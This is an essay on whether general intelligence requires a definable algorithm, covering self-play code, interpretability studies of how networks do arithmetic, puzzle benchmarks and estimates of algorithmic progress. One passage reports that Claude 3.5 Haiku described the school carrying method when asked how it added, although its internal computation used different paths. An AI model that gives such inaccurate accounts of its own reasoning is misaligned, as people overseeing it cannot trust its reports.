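One of their examples is again Euclid's method. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder. An older version, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 544 and 119, the first takes four divisions and the second takes eight subtractions. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. Translating them into Turing machines doesn't settle the question. A machine that writes numbers as rows of tally marks would most naturally divide by repeated subtraction, so the two versions would become the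 same. If the machine used decimal numbers and long division, they would remain different, but then one could ask whether converting the numbers had changed the algorithm.

Another example is a program that looks up the answers to six yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question, and then looks up a result, making seven look-ups in all. A second program has a separate rule for every combination of answers to all 63 questions that could come up, which makes 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18, rules. If each program's work counts as one step, both go from the same starting state to the same final state. Blass and colleagues therefore count them as the same, and say that anyone who cares about the extra work should record the look-ups in the state.

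This is much like the difference between Block's table and Aunt Bertha, the person it copies. The two could be running the same algorithm if a step is a whole reply, but their algorithms are completely different if the description includes the work behind each reply. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) state the general conclusion in their title, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

The number of steps a procedure takes can also depend heavily on the kind of machine used to describe it. Gurevich notes that to check whether a text of length n reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with a single tape needs a number of steps that grows like n²/log n, even if the tape has several dimensions. With two ordinary tapes, the number grows only in proportion to n. For a million characters, that is roughly 50 billion steps against a million, ignoring constant factors. Both machines compute the same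 function, so even though a universal machine can compute whatever a brain computes, we can infer little from that about how the brain does it.

For the same reason, whether a system uses one algorithm or many depends on how we describe it. A program that selects among a hundred specialised methods is one algorithm if we describe it as a whole, and a hundred and one if we count the selector and each method separately.

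### Seven candidates

The table compares seven proposals by whether the next step is always exact, whether an ordinary computer can carry out each step, and whether the procedure stops.

| Candidate | Conditions it meets | Choices left to the builder |
|---|---|---|
| The AIXI equation | Exact as mathematics, but a computer can't finish calculating even one action | The universal machine, the rewards, the length of the agent's life, and some replacement for the sum over all programs |
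| Levin search | Exact, and a computer can carry out every step. It stops only if some program solves the problem | The programming language, a test for correct answers, and when to give up |
| Gradient descent on a transformer | The update rule is exact. With all settings chosen, the procedure meets every condition | The network's size and layout, the text and how to divide it into tokens, what to count as an error, the step size, the random starting weights, and when to stop |
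| A trained model with fixed weights | Exact and computable for each token, apart from any random choice of the token. It needs a rule for when to stop writing | How to pick a token from the probabilities, and the harness, including any memory and tools |
| Minsky's society | Some of its parts have a rough job description, but there is no exact next step | Which agents to include, what each one does, how they communicate, how managers settle conflicts, and how the whole system learns |
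| "Self-play" | None | Nearly everything, including the game, the learner and the way to score results |
| "Intelligence is prediction" | None, because it doesn't tell anyone to do anything | What to predict, from what data, by what method, and how to turn predictions into actions |

Exactness is a poor guide to usefulness. AIXI is defined exactly but can't be run. A trained model is among the most definite items in the table, but writing it down requires listing all its weights, and that list explains very little. If such a model were generally intelligent, we would know that an algorithm for general intelligence exists but not how it works.

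The slogan "intelligence is prediction" is at the other extreme. It fits both Solomonoff's formula, which is uncomputable, and GPT-3, which finishes each prediction in a fraction of a second, so it leaves out everything that makes them different.

How hard a procedure's open choices are to settle matters more than how many there are. If a routine search can settle them, the procedure is nearly as good as a complete one. For example, an engineer who doesn't know the best step size for gradient descent can try twenty values on a small network and keep the one that works best. Nobody can do the same with Minsky's agents, because there is no list of possible agents to try and no quick test for a good one.

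### Self-play, from slogan to code

In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself. To turn that into code for even a tiny game, a programmer has to make at least these ten decisions:

1. The game. There are ten sticks, two players take turns to remove one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stick wins.
2. What the program sees. It sees only how many sticks are left.
3. What it remembers. For each number of sticks and each move, it records how often it has made the move and how often it went on to win.
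4. The opponent. Both players use the same, current memory. An older copy could also have served as the opponent.
5. How it chooses a move. It takes the move with the best record of wins.
6. How it explores. One turn in ten, it picks a move at random.
7. How it treats untried moves. They count as having a win rate of zero, and if moves are tied, it removes as few sticks as possible.
8. Who gets the credit. Every move by the winner counts as a win, including the bad ones.
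9. How much old games count. They count as much as recent ones, although the program played worse then.
10. When to stop. It stops after 50,000 games.

With these decisions made, the program is short. This is a complete version in Python:

```python
import random

wins, plays = {}, {}

def rate(n, k):
    return wins.get((n, k), 0) / plays.get((n, k), 1)

def choose(n, explore):
    moves = range(1, min(3, n) + 1)
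    if random.random() < explore:
        return random.choice(moves)
    return max(moves, key=lambda k: rate(n, k))

for game in range(50000):
    n, history = 10, []
    while n > 0:
        k = choose(n, 0.1)
        history.append((n, k))
        n = n - k
    won = 1                      # the last player to move has won
    for move in reversed(history):
        plays[move] = plays.get(move, 0) + 1
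        wins[move] = wins.get(move, 0) + won
        won = 1 - won            # the players alternate

for n in range(1, 11):
    print(n, "sticks left: take", choose(n, 0))
```

The best strategy is to leave the opponent a multiple of four sticks, because one can then answer any move by taking enough sticks to bring the total for the two moves to four. The right first move from ten sticks is therefore to take two. With the settings above, the program should discover this on its own.

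Changing one number is enough to ruin the program. Every move starts with a win rate of zero, so if the chance of a random move is zero instead of 0.1, both players take one stick each time and the second player wins. The winner's moves, from odd numbers of sticks, now have a perfect record. The loser's moves, from even numbers, still have a win rate of zero, tied with all the untried moves. Both players therefore repeat their moves, and the program plays the same game 50,000 times without ever trying to take two sticks.

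The Go program AlphaZero differed on many of these decisions. It used a neural network in place of the table of results and chose moves by searching possible continuations. It still relied on exact rules for which moves were legal and who had won.

General intelligence makes the first and eighth decisions much harder. Two copies of a program could argue about how to fix a leaking pipe, but winning the argument wouldn't show that the fix works. The builder would need a realistic simulation of plumbing, a real pipe or some other way to judge the answer, and something similar for every other subject. The slogan "self-play" specifies only part of the fourth decision.

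### "We just need X"

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* warns against this kind of slogan. Tsvi says he often hears that "we just need X" to get artificial general intelligence, where X might be memory, self-play, continual learning or neural networks that modify their own weights. One version of the argument is that current methods can learn anything from enough data and self-play generates unlimited data, so general intelligence must be near. But a large amount of data isn't enough to support that conclusion, since the data could be 50,000 copies of the same stick game.

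Tsvi's main objection is that having some kind of X doesn't mean having the full, general version that people imagine. For example, AlphaZero succeeded through self-play, and one could say that evolution produced human intelligence through a sort of self-play too. But Tsvi argues that the self-play of evolution, and of children, is much richer and contains more structural ideas than a program playing a game against its own copy. He compares treating them as the same to the politician's syllogism: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this.

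His warning doesn't show that any particular X is insufficient. Sometimes a design is complete except for one missing piece. But someone who claims this should be able to describe the rest of the design, and in Tsvi's experience people usually can't.

Tsvi made a similar point in his dialogue with Demski, who had mentioned giving a 50% chance in 2016 that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could be "the right paradigm" for general intelligence. Tsvi asked whether universal computation was also the right paradigm. Any artificial general intelligence will be a computer program, and learning this would be real progress for someone who had never heard of computation, but it would leave almost everything about the program undecided. Similarly, even if every part of the first general intelligence uses deep learning, people could understand deep learning very well without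 knowing how to build that intelligence. Tsvi compares this to drawing a cordon closer to the mouth of a cave. The people outside may feel that they have the cave surrounded, but they don't know how deep it goes.

Demski replied that by a paradigm he meant a collection of concepts, terms, styles of argument, standards of rigour and practical know-how. He counted a paradigm as the right one for superintelligence if it is adequate to the task given reasonable time, talent and other resources, in amounts that can be specified if necessary. By that standard, universal computation isn't the right paradigm. He also thought Tsvi needed the same notion, since Tsvi expected that OpenAI's kind of work wouldn't lead to general intelligence however long the company kept at it.

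This is a good reply, because an incomplete procedure can be very valuable to people who know how to complete it. A paradigm in Demski's sense resembles one of Cleland's recipes, with researchers as the cooks. But the reply also changes the question. Saying that deep learning is adequate for a certain group of researchers over ten years forecasts what they will work out, and the forecast could be true even if nobody today can write down the algorithm. Adequacy also depends heavily on how much time and talent is available. Given a thousand years and enough talented people, "write a computer program" might be adequate.

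Demski also said that the choice of paradigm within machine learning hasn't mattered much historically. He thinks genetic algorithms, which improve programs by mutation and selection, do about as well as deep learning when people put similar ingenuity and computing power into them. He offered no evidence for this in the dialogue, and many researchers would dispute it. If he is right, most of the credit for recent AI systems belongs to the people who made the many smaller choices, and we can learn little about those choices from the name of the paradigm. Tsvi was arguing something fairly close to this.

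## Whether trained networks run algorithms or collections of shortcuts

A trained network with fixed weights follows exact steps, so in one sense it runs an algorithm. But those steps could amount to a compact method, like the school method of multiplication, or to thousands of narrow rules that happen to cover the questions people ask. The view that a simple learning procedure is enough for general intelligence depends on training producing methods that carry over to new problems. If training mostly produces shortcuts, good results on familiar problems are weak evidence of how a network will do on unfamiliar ones. Much of the most careful work on this question has been on arithmetic, where researchers know what a compact method looks like.

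### Why a good score doesn't reveal the method

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out a logical error in many claims about AI. People reason that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test, so a model that passes it is generally intelligent. This doesn't follow, because the model could have passed without general intelligence, just as a student could pass an exam by having seen the answer key.

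One of his examples asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners, both red, are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one red and one black square, while the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. Both methods give the right answer for this board, but the second also works immediately for a much larger one.

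Test designers can also be wrong about what their test requires. Winogrande, a test of common sense, uses sentences like "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The model has to work out who "they" are. Roitblat suggests that a model might get this right only because "feared" tends to appear more often with "councilmen" than with "demonstrators".

He concludes that benchmarks provide no evidence about whether general intelligence produced the answers. It would be fairer to call them weak evidence. If the questions are new, the system can't have looked up the answers, and nobody could build Block's giant table, so we can dismiss it as an explanation of a good conversation. But even on a well-designed test, several methods could usually produce the same results, which is a good reason to look inside the network.

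### Looking inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's weights compute. One standard technique is activation patching, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used on subtraction and other arithmetic. In outline, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and record the output of each of its parts.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one part with the recorded one.
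3. Check how far the probability of the right answer, 158, falls and how far the probability of 38 rises.
4. Repeat this for every part and for many pairs of problems.

To test whether part of a network matters, researchers replace it or switch it off, which is called ablation, and see whether the answer changes a lot. Neither technique shows what the part computes. To find that out, researchers usually guess a formula for it, replace the part's real values with the formula's, and check whether the model still works.

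### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave one of the most complete accounts of a method learned by a neural network. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 50 + 90 is 27. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

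At first the network memorised the 30% of pairs it was trained on and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Memorisation can't explain correct answers on pairs the network wasn't trained on, so it must have learned some kind of method.

The method turns numbers into angles. The calculation for 50 + 90 on a single dial with 113 marks goes like this:

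1. Each mark is 360/113 degrees from the next, so 50 is at 159.3° and 90 is at 286.7°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.9354 and 0.3536 for 50, and 0.2878 and −0.9577 for 90.
2. The rule cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b gives (−0.9354 × 0.2878) − (0.3536 × −0.9577) = 0.0694. The matching rule for sines gives 0.9976. These are the cosine and sine of 86.0°, which is where the two rotations end up together.
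3. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its mark and 86.0°. The mark for 27 is at 86.0°, so 27 scores 1, the highest possible score.

On this dial, 28 would score 0.998, so a little noise could easily change the answer. The trained network instead used mainly five faster dials, on which adding 1 turns the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. The correct answer scores 1 on each of these dials, for a total of 5 if all five count equally. On the same dials, 28 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of −1.97.

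Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the five dials' frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the other frequencies improved performance slightly. The mechanism had been forming gradually before the jump in accuracy, which came when training removed the memorised answers.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a compact method nobody gave it. It fits Gwern's argument that a method eventually becomes easier to learn than a long list of answers. But in these experiments, grokking didn't happen without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The network also isn't general, even though it runs an elegant algorithm. It can only add modulo 113, and by Choi's standard it doesn't "know" addition, because its range is fixed at 12,769 questions.

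*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic patterns and the same trigonometric rules in a network that generates its answers as images.

Multiplication was more confusing, because earlier researchers had found a jumble of frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were using a mathematical tool suited to addition, and that the network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, which are the second and fourth powers, one can add the exponents to get 6 and look up the sixth power, which is 1. This is correct, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. A network can therefore look like a mess of shortcuts just because researchers have described it in the wrong terms.

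### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks can learn different methods from the same data. The researchers trained small networks to add modulo 59, slightly varying the design, training settings and random starting weights. Some networks used the rotation method, now known as the Clock, while others used a method the researchers named the Pizza.

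The Pizza method takes the point halfway between two numbers on the dial. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 5 + 9 all come to 2 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line that runs from 1 through the centre to 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. The midpoint doesn't identify the sum of two opposite numbers, because the midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although their sums are different.

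A Clock network's confidence in its answer should not depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while a Pizza network's confidence should drop when they are nearly opposite on a dial. In one network without a working attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens), the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs on each dial, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

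That network compensated for the weakness by using several dials, which put different numbers opposite each other. It got 32.8% of sums right with one dial and 91.4% with three. Since the dials are unreliable rules individually but work well together, an algorithm and a collection of heuristics are hard to tell apart even in a network this small.

It is also debatable whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each dial provides something like a rough remainder, and the network combines them. As Blass and colleagues argued about Euclid's method, whether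 these count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so their methods could be much less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using numbers small enough for the model to read each as a single token.

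In the smaller Llama 3 model, the identified parts accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it solved correctly. About 200 units per layer in the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for good accuracy. Many of these units responded to a simple pattern, such as a number being even or an operand falling in a certain range. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. For each operation, an automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units to at least one such pattern.

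A language model answers 226 − 68 by combining rules, none of which gives 158 on its own. Each rule slightly raises the probability of 158, and the model outputs 158 because that number gets more total support than any other. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and say that the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorised answers.

They tested this by switching off all the units for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't drop to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia, switching off the 25 most relevant units in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The rules also developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

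The problems the model got wrong had more relevant units on average, although the researchers had expected that it might fail on problems covered by too few rules. On the problems it got wrong, the units gave slightly less support to the correct answer. No particular step went wrong, unlike when a child forgets to carry a digit.

The experiments show convincingly that these units matter, but the conclusion that the model has no algorithm is less secure. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories themselves, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own ideas on a model. They also say the results might differ for models that read each digit separately, because the school method depends on separate digits.

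### Two views of the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B again, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that all three use the Clock. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a helix, or spiral. Position along the spiral gives the number's rough size, and position around several circles gives its remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention in roughly layers 9 to 14 copies the two spirals to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a spiral for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. Replacing a number's real representation with their fitted spiral restored most of the model's ability to add.

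They couldn't isolate the Clock's central step, which combines the two spirals. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric rule from the example above, but allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together. The spiral also did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. So there is strong evidence for how the models represent numbers, but weaker evidence that they run a complete algorithm.

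The two studies may partly be describing the same thing. A unit that follows the circle for division by 2 looks like a rule about even numbers, and one that follows a slow wave looks like a rule about a range of results. Researchers who examine such units separately will therefore find a bag of heuristics, even if the units together perform a rotation. Nikankin and colleagues would probably not consider this a full explanation, since they regard periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

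Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mixture of methods in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concluded that the sum was near 92.
- The other worked out the last digit. It had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

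Combining the rough path's result with the last digit gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The rough path alone would often be wrong, and the last digit alone would leave ten possible answers below 100.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. It presumably learned that explanation from human-written text, separately from learning to add. So we can't find out which method a model uses just by asking it.

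### Longer problems

A compact procedure should keep working on problems longer than those in the training data. The arithmetic studies can't test this, because the small networks accept only a fixed set of numbers and the language models added or subtracted numbers encoded as single tokens. Puzzles are a better test, since a researcher can make them longer without changing the rules.

Researchers at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with similar models that don't (DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, for example). The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles and used less text. The thinking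 models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones.

The researchers also gave models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, and they still failed on larger puzzles. It is short enough to write as a program:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print("Move a disk from", start, "to", end)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, end)
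```

The program first moves all but the largest disk out of the way, then moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top. It stays the same length for any number of disks, but the solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and fifteen take 32,767.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the experiment mistook limits on output length for limits on reasoning. If each move takes ten tokens, a full solution for fifteen disks is over 300,000 tokens long, and a model that can't write that much will fail even if it has the right method. The paper also argues that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. It recommends accepting answers in other forms, and a program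 like the one above would be an obvious choice.

The objection about length explains failures only when the answer is too long for the model's output limit. A solution for ten disks would take about 10,000 tokens, so a failure at that size needs another explanation, perhaps that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 60% chance of solving nine disks, 36% for ten and 13% for eleven. For fifteen disks the chance is about 6 in 10^15, which would show up as zero in any experiment.

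This suggests measuring the error rate per step, since the total score doesn't distinguish a procedure from shortcuts. If a model follows the right procedure with occasional slips, its success rate should fall on longer puzzles roughly as its error rate per step predicts. If it relies on patterns from familiar puzzles, it should make many more errors per step on unfamiliar ones, even when the individual steps are no harder.

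A model that can run code could write the program above and let a computer make all 32,767 moves without a mistake. If the question is what the whole system can do, the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) is part of the procedure, even though some people would say that the computer solved the puzzle. People use calculators and paper to solve problems too.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of that larger system, though, because many textbooks include its solution and a model could write the program from memory. A puzzle with newly invented rules would be better, provided someone first checks that it can be solved. The models in Apple's experiment also date from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

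### Shared parts

The other useful sign of a general procedure is that the same internal part performs the same function in many different tasks. If a model used separate shortcuts for sums, dates and tables, switching off one shortcut should not affect the others.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the part that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active outside ordinary sums. It helped predict the end time of an astronomical measurement that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. It was also active when the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

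So even a memorised table entry can be general in an important way, because the model uses it wherever addition is needed. The researchers did not work out how the model detects that a journal citation requires addition. That detection seems closer to general intelligence than the addition itself.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used some of the same internal concepts to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. This supports the view that scale makes a network more unified, though the finding compares only two models.

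Networks can also reuse parts that researchers copy into them. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers and worked out its method. They copied the small network into a larger one, then trained the larger one on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. It used the copied parts for both operations. Training can build on a good procedure when one is available, but the experiment doesn't show how often a network would find one by itself.

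These results are hard to extend to general reasoning. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and a person needs several hours to understand what it shows for a prompt of tens of words. On a hard problem, a model may write thousands of words of reasoning. So neither the rotations found in small networks nor the heuristics found for subtraction show whether a language model can or does plan a repair by a compact method.

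Arithmetic is also unusually easy to investigate because people already know several good ways to add. Researchers could recognise a rotation, but they still missed the method for multiplication at first. Nobody has a comparable description of how to judge whether a new scientific concept is worth pursuing. If a network had a compact method for judging this, researchers might well look at its units one by one and report a bag of heuristics.

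## Whether progress has come from scale or from new ideas

Nobody yet understands large networks well enough to say whether they run a general procedure, but the history of AI systems also provides evidence. A simple learning procedure may well be enough if companies got most of the improvement by spending more on one method, but more ideas are probably missing if every large advance needed a new one.

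### How quickly methods have improved

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much computation they save. If one model takes 10^24 operations to train, and a year later another reaches the same scores with a quarter of that, methods have become four times as efficient. People call this algorithmic progress, but the measure includes every gain that doesn't come from more computation, such as gains from better training text.

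Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell to about a third of its previous level each year. They estimated a 22,000-fold reduction overall, though halving every eight months, as they also report, would give about 93,000-fold over eleven full years, so the figures don't quite match. Rapid gains also occur elsewhere in computer science. They cite a comparison of programs for true-or-false labelling puzzles, in which new programs on old computers solved about as many puzzles as old programs on new computers.

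Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, put many benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year, with wide uncertainty. As a check, the researchers looked for individual models that matched older ones with less computation, a method they called "quite unreliable". Those gains ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers only 2023 to 2025 and estimates 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how the results are averaged. It forecasts 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

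One reason for the spread is that catching up is easier than leading. A company can train a small model to copy a large one, which is known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and needed 3% of the computation. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the computation used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

Annual rates calculated from short intervals can also be misleading. If a model uses a fifth of the computation to match one released a month earlier, the implied efficiency gain is 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

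Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Some of these estimates falsely assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The critic Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

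There is also reason to doubt the higher figures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet both models are Transformers, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They started with a small modern Transformer and swapped out its improvements one at a time, including its activation function, its way of marking word positions and its optimiser. Most of these improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from the Transformer itself, multiplied to 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9 because their effects partly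 overlapped. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and networks that use only some of their weights at a time brought the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

They then trained networks of many sizes and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, whereas a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. With C as the number of training operations, and assuming that no model can get its loss below 1.9, the fitted curves were:

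Early-style Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as C grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more computation an LSTM would need to do as well:

| Operations used to train the Transformer | An LSTM would need |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | about 14 times as many |
| 10^19 | about 130 times as many |
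| 10^22 | about 1,300 times as many |

A comparison of the two designs would therefore show a modest improvement on a small computer and an enormous one in a large data centre. Only the first row is within the range of the experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times since the LSTM at the computing budgets of 2023. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, dividing the budget between network size and text in Chinchilla's proportions contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the first two changes 88%.

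The total is very uncertain. It could range from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 operations. The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the two changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the exponents.

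This is evidence against Demski's claim, in his dialogue with Tsvi, that the choice between Transformers and older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, hadn't mattered much when people put similar ingenuity and computing power into them. He is nearly right at small scale, but at the scale of 2023 the choice seems to matter a great deal, unless people had put less ingenuity into LSTMs.

The result also means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year, with more computation each time. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise compared with last year's Transformer, because nobody has changed the method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this kind of dependence on scale as weak evidence against extrapolating past progress.

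*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for the extreme case. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, A, by the training computation, T. The alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 instead gives 100 × 100 = 10,000. In a world like this, a better algorithm would go unused until someone had a big enough computer to run it.

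Researchers may also need big computers to recognise a good idea. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they had ever larger computers. If computing budgets had stayed flat, they might have looked for and found methods that work well with little computation.

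Scale and ideas are hard to separate. The Transformer was a new idea, and most of its value came from the scaling that followed. Tsvi has a good analogy for the trend lines people draw through such a history. If the number of horses pulling a carriage doubles from one to two to four to eight, it would be a mistake to conclude that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles kept getting more powerful, but only because people invented other kinds of engine.

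### Better data and longer reasoning

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which some researchers think is the largest source of progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling everything except computation "algorithmic" is misleading, because companies have put huge effort into filtering text and generating it for the tasks they care about.

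*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author for the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes an experiment comparing the change in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the change in data from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest collections draw on the whole internet, and some use a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and his co-author write that, on a naive reading, better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, and changes to the model mattered much less.

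This fits better with Gundlach's results than it first appears. Patel's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the most valuable design change. Gundlach's team also found that later changes to the Transformer helped only a little.

GPT-5 is the clearest recent case of progress without more training computation. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI had found it more worthwhile, for the time being, to train a smaller model to reason at length. According to another Epoch AI estimate, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training computation would have. But reasoning models also use much more computation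 each time they answer a question, so part of the computation has moved from training to answering.

Training models to reason on problems with checkable answers was a change in method, so it is a good counterexample to the idea that only size matters. But the change was modest, since it used the same networks and gradient descent.

### ARC-AGI as a test of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a way to tell general ability from accumulated skill. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knows, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after a billion games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten.

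Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help much. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

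He expected that larger language models would keep failing, because training on more text gives a model more skills without making it better at learning new ones. For several years he was right. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, despite a huge increase in scale.

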